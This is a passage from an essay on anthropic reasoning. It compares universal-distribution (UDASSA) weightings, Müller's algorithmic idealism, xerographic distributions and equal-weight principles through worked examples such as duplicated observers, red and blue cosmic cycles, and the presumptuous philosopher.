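One short program copies its random input tape to the output, which gives every sequence of flips the probability it would have with a fair coin. Another copies the first million bits and then prints heads forever. Copying the million bits lowers both programs' weights equally, but the second program also needs instructions for when and how to switch. If these take 30 bits, it has about a billionth of the copying program's weight. A thousand heads in a row is therefore far more probable than the Born rule's 2^(−1000), as stated in the post. It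 is still extremely unlikely, because the copying program has much more weight and divides it among 2^1000 sequences, nearly all of which look random.

The discussion under a related post, *Born rule or universal prior?*, covers in more detail how many bits it takes to specify the switch. One commenter estimates about log n bits for a switch after n flips. The post's author objects that some enormous numbers, such as those built from towers of exponents, have very short descriptions, so the universal distribution might give a relatively high probability to a switch after that many flips. The commenter adds that the number of bits would fall to a constant if a hypothesis could refer directly to "now". The author later concedes that his argument fails because he had wrongly pictured the universal distribution as a mixture of deterministic programs that print infinite strings. In a note at the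 end of the post, he credits a comment by Dai with showing the mistake.

Before conceding, the author had suggested flipping a coin a limited number of times and searching for short programs that reproduce the results. He thought a failed search would be evidence against the universal distribution. A commenter asked what the evidence would favour instead. If it favours a uniform distribution, on which all sequences are equally likely, then the experimenter must have started with a mixture of the universal and uniform distributions. Such a mixture is itself universal, so the experimenter has only learned something within a universal distribution. This is a good defence of the universal distribution's flexibility, but it also means that no record of flips could count against universal distributions as a class.

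The Born rule raises a separate question about which observers get the weight. Suppose the Born probabilities of two outcomes are 75% and 25%. Someone who counted one branch per outcome would give each outcome 50%, and ten measurements would reproduce the table of Nora's lists exactly. Christiano compares the Born rule with one that makes probabilities proportional to the amplitudes instead of their squares, which would give these outcomes about 63% and 37%. If the more probable outcome occurs in 750 of 1,000 measurements, the results favour the Born rule over this alternative by more than ten trillion to one.

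If only one outcome of each measurement ever happens, this is an ordinary test of a physical probability. But in a many-worlds universe, there are also branches in which physicists got that outcome 634 times. Their records support the unsquared rule, and that rule gives most of the weight to observers like them. The evidence in our branch therefore shows which rule has described our past, much as a list of rooms does for one of Nora's successors.

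Christiano accepts that his case for the Born rule is of this kind. He regards the rule for selecting observers as part of the laws of physics and expects it to keep holding because it has held so far. A rule that was unsquared until an experiment began and squared afterwards would be a less simple fit to the past. This reasoning works reasonably well for quantum experiments, where the same rule has described an enormous number of past results. Nora has no such history before her first duplication. After several rounds, she can also meet people whose histories support other rules, which no physicist has done.

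### The probability of one's next experience

Nora's successors are looking back when they weigh their lists. UDASSA applies here because a list is part of an observer-moment's evidence, so one can ask how much weight belongs to moments with a certain kind of list. But before the first round, Nora might want to know how likely she is to wake up in Room 1. In his reply to Christiano, Dai argued that UDASSA cannot answer such questions. It gives each observer-moment a weight but does not link the moments into a life.

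In Dai's example, a person is copied and the copy is then copied, which leaves three people. Suppose these three have equal weights. Dividing up the final weights gives a probability of 1/3 of ending up as the original. Going step by step gives 1/2 if the two people after the first copying have equal weights, because nobody copies the original again. Both calculations use the same weights for the observer-moments, so those weights alone don't determine the probability of ending up as the original. Dai thought that a pure version of UDASSA would give up the idea of "remaining me", and people would make choices using only the weights of the moments.

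Müller makes the link between moments a law of nature. *Law without law* postulates only that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. He has since developed this into a view he calls algorithmic idealism. In the version McQueen and Müller describe as the bit model, an observer's complete state, including memories she is not aware of, is a finite string x. Her next state is x with a 0 or a 1 added at the end. The chance of each bit is the probability that the universal distribution M gives it after x, rescaled so that the two chances add to 1. The rescaling is necessary because some programs stop printing after x.

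These chances do not represent anyone's beliefs. *Law without law* gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table, which will probably experience falling even if it has no idea that the edge is there. A state also has no location. McQueen and Müller compare asking which of two brains in exactly the same state you are to asking whether the number five is really the fingers of the left hand or of the right. So for exact duplicates there are no weights that could be wrong, only the chances of what comes next.

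In the bit model, chances multiply from one step to the next. In Dai's example, this gives a chance of roughly 1/2 of ending up as the original, if everyone learns after each copying which person they are and the possible continuations are about equally compressible. Müller therefore answers the question UDASSA left open, but he does so by adding a postulate UDASSA lacks.

A computable world W and a computable pointer that follows one string inside it, such as the state of someone's brain, together determine μ_W, the probabilities of what happens to that string. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ_W)), an observer's chances will converge to these probabilities, and her experience will look more and more as if she lived in W. Observers should therefore expect to find themselves in an apparently external world with simple laws, although the theory does not assume one.

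Suppose your world W makes it almost certain that you will see your friend watch the sun rise tomorrow. In most theories it follows trivially that your friend will see it too, but Müller has to prove this, because in his theory your friend's chances depend on her own state. He shows that the first-person and third-person probabilities nearly agree if her state is much more complex than the shortest program for the third-person probabilities. If this condition fails, the two can differ substantially, and Müller calls the result a probabilistic zombie.

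These theorems do not determine Nora's probabilities. In a world that contains the copying machine, a pointer needs a rule for which copy it follows after each duplication. One simple pointer always follows the copy in Room 1. Others follow a copy selected at random, with probabilities of 50/50 or 75/25. All of these pointers have short descriptions, so the theorem gives each some chance of describing Nora's future. Müller's law is therefore in much the same position as the mixture that learns from its own record.

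The choice of universal machine also matters for a single duplication. McQueen and Müller count as predictions only the claims that hold on every machine, in particular claims about long strings, and they concede that the bit model does not quite provide concrete numbers. For a patient whose two brain hemispheres end up in different bodies, they give each successor a chance of about 50%, because the two continuations are about equally compressible. An advantage of only 1.6 bits for one continuation would turn 50/50 into 75/25, and changing the machine can easily make a difference that large.

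McQueen also doubts that the chances are chances of anything. If a self moves from one state to the next, then in the split-brain case it enters only one of the two bodies. Nobody could tell which one, and the other would seem to be empty. If selves are loose collections of similar states, something has to determine which states belong to which self. Philosophers usually appeal to continuity in space and time, but Müller's states are not located in space or time. A self also can't be defined by the most probable steps, because then an improbable experience would by definition happen to someone else.

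Müller answers that his theory needs no definition of "me", just as physicists can use quantum mechanics without agreeing on what a measurement is. On his account, all the successors are equally conscious, so no body is left empty, and the chances describe what someone should expect before being copied. But physicists who disagree about measurement can still compare quantum probabilities with frequencies that everyone in the laboratory can see, and a duplication provides no shared frequency to compare the chances with.

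### Whether success in physics would support the answer

Müller (2025) agrees that outsiders cannot check these chances directly. In *Algorithmic idealism*, he imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him and simulate him after his death. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. Trying the procedure on a thousand people and counting how many wake up would not answer his question. Every simulated person would report having just woken from a deathbed, even if each patient's own experience had ended and a copy with the same memories had replaced him. Müller thinks the question has an answer, but that one can verify it only privately.

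*Law without law* suggests an indirect test. Most claims about copying and simulation are isolated guesses, but a single theory might cover both those cases and ordinary physics. Müller argues that if such a theory made successful predictions in physics, we would have reason to trust it more about the cases we cannot check. Scientists often reason this way, as when they trust general relativity about the inside of a black hole, even though someone who fell in could never send back a report.

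How much the argument supports depends on what rival rules predict. A rival could agree with Müller's rule except when a machine duplicates someone, in which case it would give each successor an equal chance. Both rules make the same predictions for every experiment without a duplication, so success in ordinary physics supports them equally. In a duplication, both imply that outsiders will see two people wake up. Müller's rule has the advantage of needing no exception, which may persuade someone who already prefers simple laws. But the choice then rests on the preference for simplicity, and whether to extend that preference to duplicates was the original question. The same difficulty arises for two universal machines whose predictions agree in ordinary physics but differ by a factor of three for Nora's rooms.

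The success in physics is also incomplete so far. In his review *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026), Sienicki points out that the strongest theorems apply only to the bit model, in which observers never forget anything. Müller has some preliminary results about quantum phenomena, but they rely on substantial assumptions and fall well short of deriving quantum theory. Sienicki thinks such a derivation would greatly strengthen the programme. It would be strong evidence that universal induction is connected to the laws of physics, but a physicist could accept the derivation and still give Nora's two successors equal chances.

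## Testing a weighting together with a theory of the universe

Nora's successors agree about what the copying machine does and disagree only about how much weight each of them should get. Cosmologists, by contrast, often compare theories that differ about what the universe contains, including what its observers see and how many see it. Our own data can then be evidence against a theory and a weighting taken together, as with the observers who saw white and red walls.

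### The pair that observation tests

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, write D₀ for all of humanity's data, including every experimental record. A physical theory T gives third-person probabilities, which concern the universe as a whole, such as the probability that D₀ occurs at least once. In a very large universe, this probability is close to 1 on any theory that allows D₀, so it does not help us choose between such theories. That requires a first-person probability, which is the probability under each theory that we have these data.

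A theory that predicts many copies of D₀ does not determine which copy is ours. Srednicki and Hartle therefore add a xerographic distribution, written ξ, which gives each copy A a probability ξ_A of being us. The probability that we will next observe q is then

Σ ξ_A × P(copy A observes q next), summing over the copies.

Suppose three of four copies will next see a red light and the fourth will see a blue one. With equal weights, we should be 75% confident of seeing red. If ξ gives the fourth copy a weight of 90%, we should be 10% confident of seeing red.

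Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, argue that a better theory would not supply ξ, using the example of a universe with deterministic laws. The laws and starting conditions settle the future of every copy, but people with the data D₀, like Lewis's two gods, still don't know which future is theirs. Quantum mechanics adds probabilities for what happens at each place, but not for which place is ours.

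Srednicki and Hartle conclude that observation tests T and ξ only as a pair. Bayes' rule for pairs is

P(T, ξ | D₀) = P(D₀ | T, ξ) × P(T, ξ) / Σ P(D₀ | T′, ξ′) × P(T′, ξ′),

where the sum runs over all the pairs under consideration. They also assume that the prior factorises:

P(T, ξ) = P(T) × P(ξ).

Their reason is that T concerns the whole universe and ξ concerns only our place in it, so an opinion about one should not affect an opinion about the other before the data are considered. Someone who is sure that all copies deserve equal weight gives the corresponding ξ a prior of 1. Srednicki and Hartle consider this too rigid, because any scientific assumption might be wrong.

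### A universe of red and blue cycles

They illustrate the method with a universe that goes through N cycles, each either entirely red or entirely blue. The colour could stand for something like the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Each cycle has a probability p of containing observers, whatever its colour, and any observers see the colour correctly. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in its rival only some are. We observe that our own cycle is red.

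The result depends on ξ. If we are typical of all observers, ξ gives equal weight to every observer in the universe, whatever colour she sees. If we are typical of our data, ξ gives equal weight to every observer who sees red and none to the others. With N_R for the number of red cycles, Srednicki and Hartle derive these likelihoods:

typical of all observers: (N_R / N) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

typical of our data: 1 − (1 − p)^(N_R).

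The expression in square brackets is the probability that the universe contains any observers. The other formula gives the probability that at least one red cycle contains observers, so it equals the third-person likelihood.

Suppose there are 100 cycles, 50 of them are red under the rival theory, and p is 0.1. The chance that all 100 cycles are empty is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, and the chance that the 50 red cycles are all empty is 0.9^50, or about 0.005.

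| Theory and weighting | Likelihood of our seeing red | Probability afterwards, if each pair starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All red, typical of all observers | 1.00 | 28.6% |
| Some red, typical of all observers | 0.50 | 14.3% |
| All red, typical of our data | 1.00 | 28.6% |
| Some red, typical of our data | 0.995 | 28.5% |

Seeing red lowers the probability of the pair "some red, typical of all observers", but we can't tell from this whether the theory or the weighting is wrong. We could keep the some-red theory and switch to the other weighting, or keep the weighting and switch to the all-red theory. The resulting pairs, "some red, typical of our data" and "all red, typical of all observers", fit the observation almost equally well, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on the priors.

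Opinions about ξ therefore affect conclusions about physics. If the two theories start out equally probable, someone certain that we are typical of all observers should end up 67% confident that all the cycles are red. Someone certain that we are typical of our data should stay at almost exactly 50%. Someone 90% confident of the first weighting ends up at about 65%. The data make T and ξ dependent, although they were independent in the prior.

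The tie remains in a bigger universe. Suppose there are 100,000 cycles, and the rival theory says that only 1,000 of them are red. The rival's likelihood falls to 0.01 if we are typical of all observers, but it is practically 1 if we are typical of observers with our data, since at least one red cycle almost certainly contains observers. This second weighting lowers a theory's likelihood only when the theory makes it doubtful that anyone sees red. If only one of the original 100 cycles were red, for example, the likelihood would be 0.1.

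Srednicki and Hartle point out that an observer can "trivially" improve a theory's fit to her data by giving weight only to observers who saw what she saw. If she does this after every observation, no result can count against a theory on which somebody gets that result. They therefore put more trust in pairs of a theory and a weighting ξ that successfully predict new data, which at least requires choosing ξ before the result is known. They apply this to a laboratory that measures a constant of nature. In a very large universe, countless laboratories run the same experiment, and a few get badly misleading results by chance. If we assume our laboratory is typical, we can predict that the next measurement will be close to the average so far, and a correct prediction supports both the assumption and the estimate.

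### Which part of a weighting the data can reach

In *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, Azhar (2018) extends the model so that each cycle can have its own probability of containing observers. He also proves that if a weighting ξ includes only observers with our data, how it divides the weight among them doesn't affect the likelihood, because the shares add up to 1.

In the example with 50 red cycles, about five of those cycles should contain observers. A weighting could give each of the five a share of 20%, or give one of them 96% and the others 1% each. The likelihood is 0.995 in both cases. If ξ also includes observers who see blue, the likelihood depends on the total weight of those who see red, but still not on how they share it. The earlier result about duplicates therefore still holds when we test a weighting and a theory as a pair. Our data can count against a weighting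 that gives too little total weight to the observers who share our data, but not against any way of dividing that total among them.

Azhar also uses the model to test the "principle of mediocrity", which he defines as giving equal weight to everyone with our data. For a fixed theory, no other weighting he considers has a higher likelihood. If the theory can vary too, a different weighting paired with a different theory can have a higher likelihood. For example, suppose there are three cycles, each with probability p of containing observers. A theory with one red cycle, combined with mediocrity, has a likelihood of p. A rival theory in which the first two cycles are red, combined with equal weights for all observers in those two cycles and none for anyone in the third, has a likelihood of p(2 − p). If p is 0.5, the first pair has a likelihood of 0.5 and the second 0.75.

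Azhar infers that we should look for the best pair and learn from it how typical we are, rather than assume the answer. But the second pair wins because its theory has more red cycles. If we combine the same theory with mediocrity, the likelihood is 1 − (1 − p)², which also equals p(2 − p). The example therefore shows that mediocrity cannot make up for a worse theory, but not that any other weighting fits better. Azhar's result matters most when some theories have no plausible version that includes mediocrity, and he has such cases in mind.

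In another of his comparisons, the result depends on p. The rival theory has two red cycles and is paired with the assumption that we are typical of all observers in all three cycles. The data favour this pair over the one-red-cycle theory paired with mediocrity when p is below about 0.63, and the reverse when p is higher. Someone who didn't know how often observers arise would therefore not know which pair the data favoured.

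### Whether there is a true weighting to find

Friederich (2018), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, doubts that anyone can test a xerographic distribution at all. He uses Bostrom's example of a dungeon with 100 cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. If all the prisoners get equal weight, each should be 90% confident that her cell is blue.

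Suppose a prisoner divides her confidence equally between this weighting and another that gives the blue cells only half the total weight. She then learns that her cell is blue. By Srednicki and Hartle's method, her confidence in equal weights rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. Friederich objects that there is no fact for her to be 64% confident about. A coin has an actual bias, even if nobody knows it, and tosses provide evidence about it, but the dungeon has no true ξ, except in the trivial sense that each prisoner is certainly herself. He also finds it incoherent for her to keep giving any probability to a ξ that puts 10% on red cells after she learns that her cell is blue.

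He would update ξ itself. The prisoner can average the two weightings, which makes her 70% confident of blue, and then rule out the red cells when she learns that her cell is blue. If each weighting gives all blue cells equal weight, each blue cell then has probability 1/90.

Srednicki and Hartle seem able to avoid the charge of incoherence by treating ξ as a statement of what to believe before learning the colour. Both methods then give the prisoner the same probabilities for where she is. They differ only over whether the 64% measures confidence in some further fact, and on that point Friederich has the better argument. A prisoner in a red cell who started with the same opinions would end up only 17% confident in equal weights. The two prisoners could agree about every cell in the dungeon without finding anything to show which of them had learned the truth about ξ.

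### The case for equal weights

Azhar later came to defend equal weights. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) propose a principle of self-locating indifference. It starts from an imagined, very long list of complete universes generated from a theory, in which each possible universe appears in proportion to its probability under the theory. According to the principle, an observer should reason as if her present moment were a random draw from all the moments on the list that share her subjective state, with an equal chance for each. Her subjective state consists of everything she believes about herself and her surroundings, whether or not it is true.

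In one example, a theory allows two universes. Universe 1 has a probability of 1/3 and contains one observer in the relevant state, who will have a heart attack within 24 hours. Universe 2 has a probability of 2/3 and contains two such observers, one of whom will have a heart attack. In a list of 3,000 universes, about 1,000 are copies of Universe 1, with 1,000 observers, and 2,000 are copies of Universe 2, with 4,000 observers. Of these 5,000 observers, 3,000 will have heart attacks (1,000 in copies of Universe 1 and 2,000 in copies of Universe 2), so each observer should put the probability of having one at 60%. Someone who kept the universes' original probabilities, without favouring the one with more observers, would get 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%.

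Azhar and colleagues derive the 60% from two assumptions and compare their argument to Elga's about Sleeping Beauty. The observers in each universe are numbered from 1. An observer who learned that she was number 1 could be in either universe, so she should give them the original odds of 1 to 2. An observer who knew that she was in Universe 2 should think it equally likely that she was number 1 or number 2. The three possible observers therefore have weights in the ratio 1:2:2, and those who will have heart attacks have three fifths of the total.

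This calculation gives more weight to universes with more observers, but only when they are possible outcomes of one theory. Azhar and colleagues do not favour theories for containing more observers, so they reject SIA as Bostrom states it. If Universes 1 and 2 belonged to rival theories with priors of 1/3 and 2/3, the probability of a heart attack would be 67% again. Their answer depends on whether we are unsure about the outcome of a chance process or about which theory is true. This distinction may be hard to make for something like the starting conditions of the universe.

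The number of observers also affects the red-blue model. Suppose half of the cycles are red, and each red cycle has a million observers while each blue cycle has one. Srednicki and Hartle's formula still gives seeing red a probability of about one half, since it depends only on whether a cycle has observers, not on how many. Azhar and colleagues' approach makes seeing red almost certain, so the some-red theory would fit our data nearly as well as the all-red theory, even if we are typical of all observers.

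### Does counting heads presuppose the answer?

Azhar and colleagues agree that no observation can test whether we are typical. Their main argument for equal weights is that such weights maximise the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. They borrow an example from the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, in which everyone at a conference wears a hat and has to bet on its colour without seeing it. Eighty per cent of the hats are white. If everyone bets on white, 80% win, whereas only half would win by guessing at random. If the same people attend 20 such conferences and always bet on white, 99.7% of them win more bets than they lose.

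Everyone can accept these numbers, but to conclude from them that *I* will probably win, I must assume that I am equally likely to be each attendee. Someone who gave every person in a black hat 16 times the weight of a person in a white hat would be 80% confident of wearing black, and would bet on it. He could agree that betting on white produces more winners, but every weighting, including his, does best by its own standard. Judging success by the fraction of observers who win already assumes that they count equally.

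This weighting of hats seems absurd, partly because we imagine that someone handed them out at random. Another example from Azhar and colleagues helps separate the effect of a random process from the effect of the weighting. Someone makes five clones of a sleeping man and gives each clone two numbers from 1 to 5. The creation number records the order in which the clones were made. The randomised number is set by tossing a fair 120-sided coin, with one side for each way of assigning the five numbers. Hartle and Srednicki had argued that it is a fallacy to reason as if a random process had selected us when none had. Their argument would seem to let a clone give each randomised number a probability of 1/5, but not each creation number.

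Azhar and colleagues see no relevant difference between the two kinds of bet. If all the clones bet on 5, one in five wins, whichever kind of number they bet on. If a correct guess wins $10 and a wrong one loses $1, 99.77% of the clones have made money on either kind of bet after 100 rounds of cloning. If each clone received his two lists of numbers unlabeled, the clones could not tell which was which, even by comparing all their lists.

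There is one difference, however. Suppose the first clone has a weight of 60% and the other four have 10% each. The probability that my randomised number is 3 is

0.6 × 1/5 + 4 × 0.1 × 1/5 = 1/5,

and it would be 1/5 for any other weights as well. But the probability that my creation number is 3 is 10% under these weights and 1/5 only if the clones have equal weights. A fair random process gives an answer that everyone can accept, whatever weighting they use. Without such a process, the answer depends on the weighting. Azhar and colleagues can still say that nothing in physics makes the first clone special. This is a good appeal to symmetry, but the betting results add little to it.

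They have a more practical worry about letting ξ vary. In a large enough universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 5 degrees above absolute zero instead of the actual 2.7, and others will measure almost any other value. If we could choose any ξ, we could give all the weight to the observers who measure 5 degrees, and a theory would then "predict" 5 degrees. We could protect nearly any theory from nearly any observation this way.

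This is a strong reason not to choose ξ freely, but equal weights are not the only way to prevent that. One could also give complicated weightings a low prior, as a universal distribution does. For example, someone could defend a theory with a weighting that includes only people who saw one particular irregular sequence of 20 coin tosses. This raises the likelihood of the sequence by a factor of about 2^20, or a million. But specifying the sequence takes about 20 bits, which lowers the weighting's prior by about the same factor, so the defender gains almost nothing.

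Azhar and colleagues also compare equal weights with a rule that treats us as atypical, in a model of a laboratory measurement. Chance errors have a standard deviation of 1% of the true value. Observers who assume that they are typical have a 95% chance of getting an estimate within 2% of the truth, while those who assume that their readings will be 10% too high have a chance of about 3 × 10^(−15). The second rule does very badly, but it is not much like a universal distribution. If the errors do not depend on where a laboratory is, weighting laboratories by how easy they are to locate leaves the chance of a good estimate at 95%. Equal weights and a universal distribution therefore largely agree in ordinary experiments.

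The argument for equal weights also covers only universes of finite size and duration. In an infinite universe, the fraction of observers who see red can depend on the order of counting. If red and blue cycles alternate forever, counting them in order gives a fraction of one half. Counting two red cycles for every blue one also reaches every cycle eventually, but it gives two thirds. Cosmologists call this the measure problem. Azhar and colleagues set it aside and expect their principle to apply once someone solves it. Srednicki and Hartle think that any freedom the physics leaves in the choice of measure should become part of the choice of ξ. The universal distribution has its clearest advantage in infinite universes, which the argument from counting does not yet cover.

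### Humans, Jovians and lizards

Hartle and Srednicki had earlier used a parable to illustrate a problem with assuming that we are typical. In theory A, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, while in theory B there are no such beings. If we assume we are typical of intelligent beings in the solar system, being human is strong evidence against A. We could then practically rule out A without ever looking at Jupiter, which seems absurd.

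Azhar and colleagues agree that the conclusion is absurd but deny that their principle leads to it. They give equal weights only to observers in the same subjective state, and humans have never been unsure whether they were Jovians. They then change the story so that the principle does apply. The "Jovians" are now people on Earth who carry a gene with no visible effects. Under theory A, 100 million people lack the gene and 100 billion have it. Under theory B, there are only 100 million people and nobody has it. Nobody can test for the gene, and nobody has counted the population.

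A patient catches a rare disease called Jovian flu. A new drug cures carriers of the gene in three days but gives everyone else a painful rash for a month. The doctor believes theory A, so he puts the odds that the patient is a carrier at 1,000 to 1 and prescribes the drug. The patient gets the rash, which had a probability of 1/1,001 on theory A and 1 on theory B. If the doctor was 99% confident of A, his confidence should fall to about 9%. Here it seems sensible to doubt a theory because it would make the patient unusual.

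But the result still depends on the weights. Suppose each carrier has a thousandth of the weight of a person without the gene. The two groups then have equal total weight under theory A, so the probability of the rash under A is 1/2, and the doctor should still be about 98% confident of A. There may be no good reason to weight carriers this way, but the rash is not evidence against it.

Friederich reaches a similar verdict about the original parable. He thinks the class should include exactly those observers we could be, given our background information. We know that we are human, so the Jovians are not in the class and their number does not matter. If we tried to set this fact aside and then treat it as new evidence, it is unclear how much else we would have to set aside. Someone who might be a Jovian presumably could not rely on data from particle accelerators that humans built. It is also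 hard to say how plausible the two theories would seem to someone who knew so little.

Cosmologists cannot always avoid this kind of forgetting. Many want to explain the measured value of the cosmological constant, which makes the expansion of the universe speed up, with theories in which the constant varies from region to region. To treat the measured value as a prediction, they have to include observers who measure other values, and therefore set aside what they already know. Azhar and colleagues suggest imagining the situation just before the discovery and asking what priors would have been reasonable then. They admit that it is hard to know how strongly later knowledge influences the answer.

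The blog post *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* discusses an example from the physicist Sean Carroll that is like the parable. Two theories agree about everything except a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti. On one theory, the planet is home to 10 trillion intelligent lizards, and on the other, it has no intelligent life. If we are a random draw from all observers, the fact that we are human seems to count strongly against the theory with the lizards. According to the post, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr cite the example in a 2017 chapter on self-locating priors and agree with Carroll that it conflicts with the assumption of a random draw.

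The post's author shares the intuition that we cannot rule out the lizards this way, but denies that there is a conflict. We understand the name "Tau Ceti" through the star's position relative to ours. Under the theory, the many lizards are therefore somewhere *else*, so it does not make it likely that we are lizards. This works for Carroll's theory as he states it. But someone could also propose a theory in which some planet has 10 trillion lizards, without specifying where it is relative to us. A random draw would then count against the theory as before, although it is hard to see why leaving out the location should make the lizards less believable.

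Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, objects more generally to penalising theories in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers they contain. He argues that this leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. Some of the penalties exceed a factor of 10^40, far more than any ordinary observation could overcome. Suppose scientists reported discovering a society whose existence carried a penalty of 10^40, and there was a one in a billion chance that they had faked their data. We would have to conclude that the data were fake, at odds of about 10^31 to 1.

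In Lacki's proposed framework, an observer makes several provisional assessments of physical theories and weights them using what she knows about who or where she is. These facts affect the weights, which change as she learns more about her location, but do not constrain the theories directly. This avoids penalizing a theory for the observers it contains, but her final opinion still depends on the weights if the provisional assessments disagree.

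### Landmarks and quarks

Whether a universal distribution penalizes a theory for extra observers depends on which locators are shortest. If they use coordinates, adding lizards around Tau Ceti does not make ours any longer, so our evidence doesn't count against the lizards' existence. If they search for intelligent beings and then pick one by number, the lizards make the number longer. With about 8 billion humans and 10 trillion lizards, the number needs about ten more bits, which lowers the weight of our evidence by a factor of about a thousand. That is roughly the same penalty as treating us as a random draw from all observers.

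UDASSA gives weights to observers with different evidence, so one can test it together with a theory in the way Srednicki and Hartle propose. The weights favour observers near easily described landmarks, as Christiano accepted, so we might expect to live near one. Suppose a theory predicts a thousand observers beside a landmark, each with a locator of 100 bits, and a trillion elsewhere, each with a locator of 150 bits. The landmark group's total weight is 1,000 × 2^(−100), and the other group's is 10^12 × 2^(−150). The weights therefore favour the landmark group by about 1.1 million to 1, although it contains only one observer in a billion.

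If we then see no landmark, the observation counts against this pair. The same theory with equal weights makes it almost certain that we would see none, so the observation does test the weights, and it favours equal weights by about a million to one. A person who accepted the theory and started out 99.9% confident of these UDASSA weights should end up about 99.9% confident of equal weights.

A supporter of UDASSA can respond by changing the theory. She could propose, for example, that the landmark is a black hole and nobody can survive beside it. She can also change the universal machine. The landmark gave each nearby observer a 50-bit advantage, which a change of machine can remove if the interpreters are 25 bits long. Real interpreters would probably be longer. But if she picks the machine only after failing to see a landmark, she gains as little support as someone who decides that we are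 typical of our data after seeing red. For the test to count, she would have to choose a machine first and work out which landmarks it favours. Nobody has yet done this even roughly for a realistic universe.

We may also be close to one landmark, the Big Bang. It is a natural starting point for a time coordinate, and we live 13.8 billion years after it. If observers will exist for trillions more years, we are very early, and a locator that counts time from the Big Bang would give early observers more weight. Equal weights might then make our position surprising, but nobody knows how many observers will live later, so it is unclear which weighting our position supports.

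Carlsmith objects that UDASSA should have led us to expect a quark's data. If everything gets a weight, our evidence has a tiny probability, but so does any long, irregular string. A low probability counts against a weighting only if some rival gives the same evidence a higher probability.

Weighting all objects equally does not provide such a rival. A human body contains more than 10^28 quarks, so a random draw from all objects would almost never select a person. Azhar and colleagues point out that if we had to be typical of life on Earth, we should expect to be single-celled organisms. To avoid such conclusions, supporters of equal weights include only observers, or only observers in our own subjective state. Finney's restriction to objects like ourselves serves much the same purpose in UDASSA.

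Once both sides exclude quarks, having a person's data no longer favours either side. The restriction fits the data for the same trivial reason as restricting the weights to observers who see red. The fact that we are people therefore cannot count as a success for UDASSA, although Finney's theory of all information objects seemed able to explain it.

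## What the weighting does to anthropic arguments

Anthropic arguments start from the fact that someone exists with certain evidence and draw conclusions about how many observers exist or what kind they are. They often use so little other evidence that the weighting decides the result. Carlsmith's coin toss, in which God creates 10 identical people on heads and 90 on tails, shows how much a conclusion can change when only the weighting changes.

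### Ten people or ninety

Suppose every room looks the same from inside and everyone knows how the coin toss works, so they all have the same evidence. As before, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10, and SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class includes only these people. Under a universal distribution, if the two worlds are equally simple, the probability of heads is the total weight of the ten people in the heads world divided by the total weight of all 100 possible people.

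Suppose every locator gives a room number in seven binary digits, which is enough for 128 rooms. The ten people on heads then have a total weight of 10/128 and the 90 on tails have 90/128, so the probability of heads is 1/10, as under SIA. But four digits are enough to number the ten rooms in the heads world. If each world uses the shortest format that covers its own rooms, the totals are 10/16 and 90/128, and the probability of heads rises to 8/17, or 47%. In both versions, everyone in the same world has the same weight.

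With coordinate locators, the answer depends on how large the two worlds are. If they are the same size, everyone's coordinates are equally long and the probability of heads is 1/10 again. If the tails world is nine times larger, its coordinates need about 3.2 more bits, so each person there has a ninth of the weight and the probability of heads is 1/2. If it is 90 times larger, the 90 people there have a tenth of the total weight of the ten in the heads world, and the probability of heads is 10/11. These coordinates give more total weight to the more densely populated world, whether or not it has more people.

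Finally, the weights could fall steeply from room to room. With Carlsmith's three-symbol code for room numbers, the first ten rooms have a total weight of 20/27, or 0.74, and the first 90 have about 0.92, so the probability of heads is 44%. If each room has half the weight of the one before, the last 80 rooms add almost no weight.

| Weighting | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| SIA | 10% |
| SSA, with only these people in the class | 50% |
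| Seven-digit numbers in both worlds | 10% |
| Shortest equal-length numbers for each world | 47% |
| Coordinates, worlds of equal size | 10% |
| Coordinates, tails world 90 times larger | 91% |
| Three-symbol room numbers | 44% |
| Weight halves from room to room | 49.98% |

In every row, the person has the same evidence that she is one of the people God created, and she knows the set-up. The starting odds come from the coin being fair, and any change from those odds comes from the weighting.

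### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher faces the same choice with much larger numbers. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) gives a version in which two cosmological theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence. Theory A predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and theory B about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that A is a trillion times more probable. Virtually no experiment could change her mind, because the chance that the experimenters cheated or made a mistake is much greater than one in a trillion.

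Suppose for simplicity that the number of observers with the philosopher's evidence equals the number of species. If an experiment then favours B by a million to one, SIA still leaves A ahead by a million to one. Her preference for A also has no upper limit, since a thousand times as many observers under A would multiply its odds against B by a thousand.

Preferring simple worlds does not stop SIA from favoring theories with huge numbers of observers. Azhar and colleagues object that under SIA any hypothesis can get a high prior by adding that it produces a huge number of observers. A number like 10^100 might take only 30 bits to specify. Adding those bits to a theory divides its prior probability by about a billion, but SIA then favors it by a factor of 10^99 over a theory with ten observers.

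Steeply falling weights limit how much A can gain from having more observers. With the three-symbol code, Kraft's inequality keeps A's total weight at or below 1, while B's ten observers have a total weight of 20/27. A can therefore gain a factor of at most 27/20, or 1.35, even if its population is infinite. After the million-to-one experiment, B is still favored by at least about 740,000 to one.

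Carlsmith suspected that milder weights would bring the presumptuousness back. Suppose everyone gets a 44-digit binary number, which is long enough for ten trillion people. A's observers then have a total weight of about 0.57, which is within Kraft's limit, but B's ten observers have a total of only 10/2^44, so A is again a trillion times more probable than B. Even if the weights are unequal, A is favoured by at least a billion to one as long as no two weights differ by more than a factor of a thousand. Kraft's inequality limits A's total weight, but the odds depend on the ratio of that total to B's.

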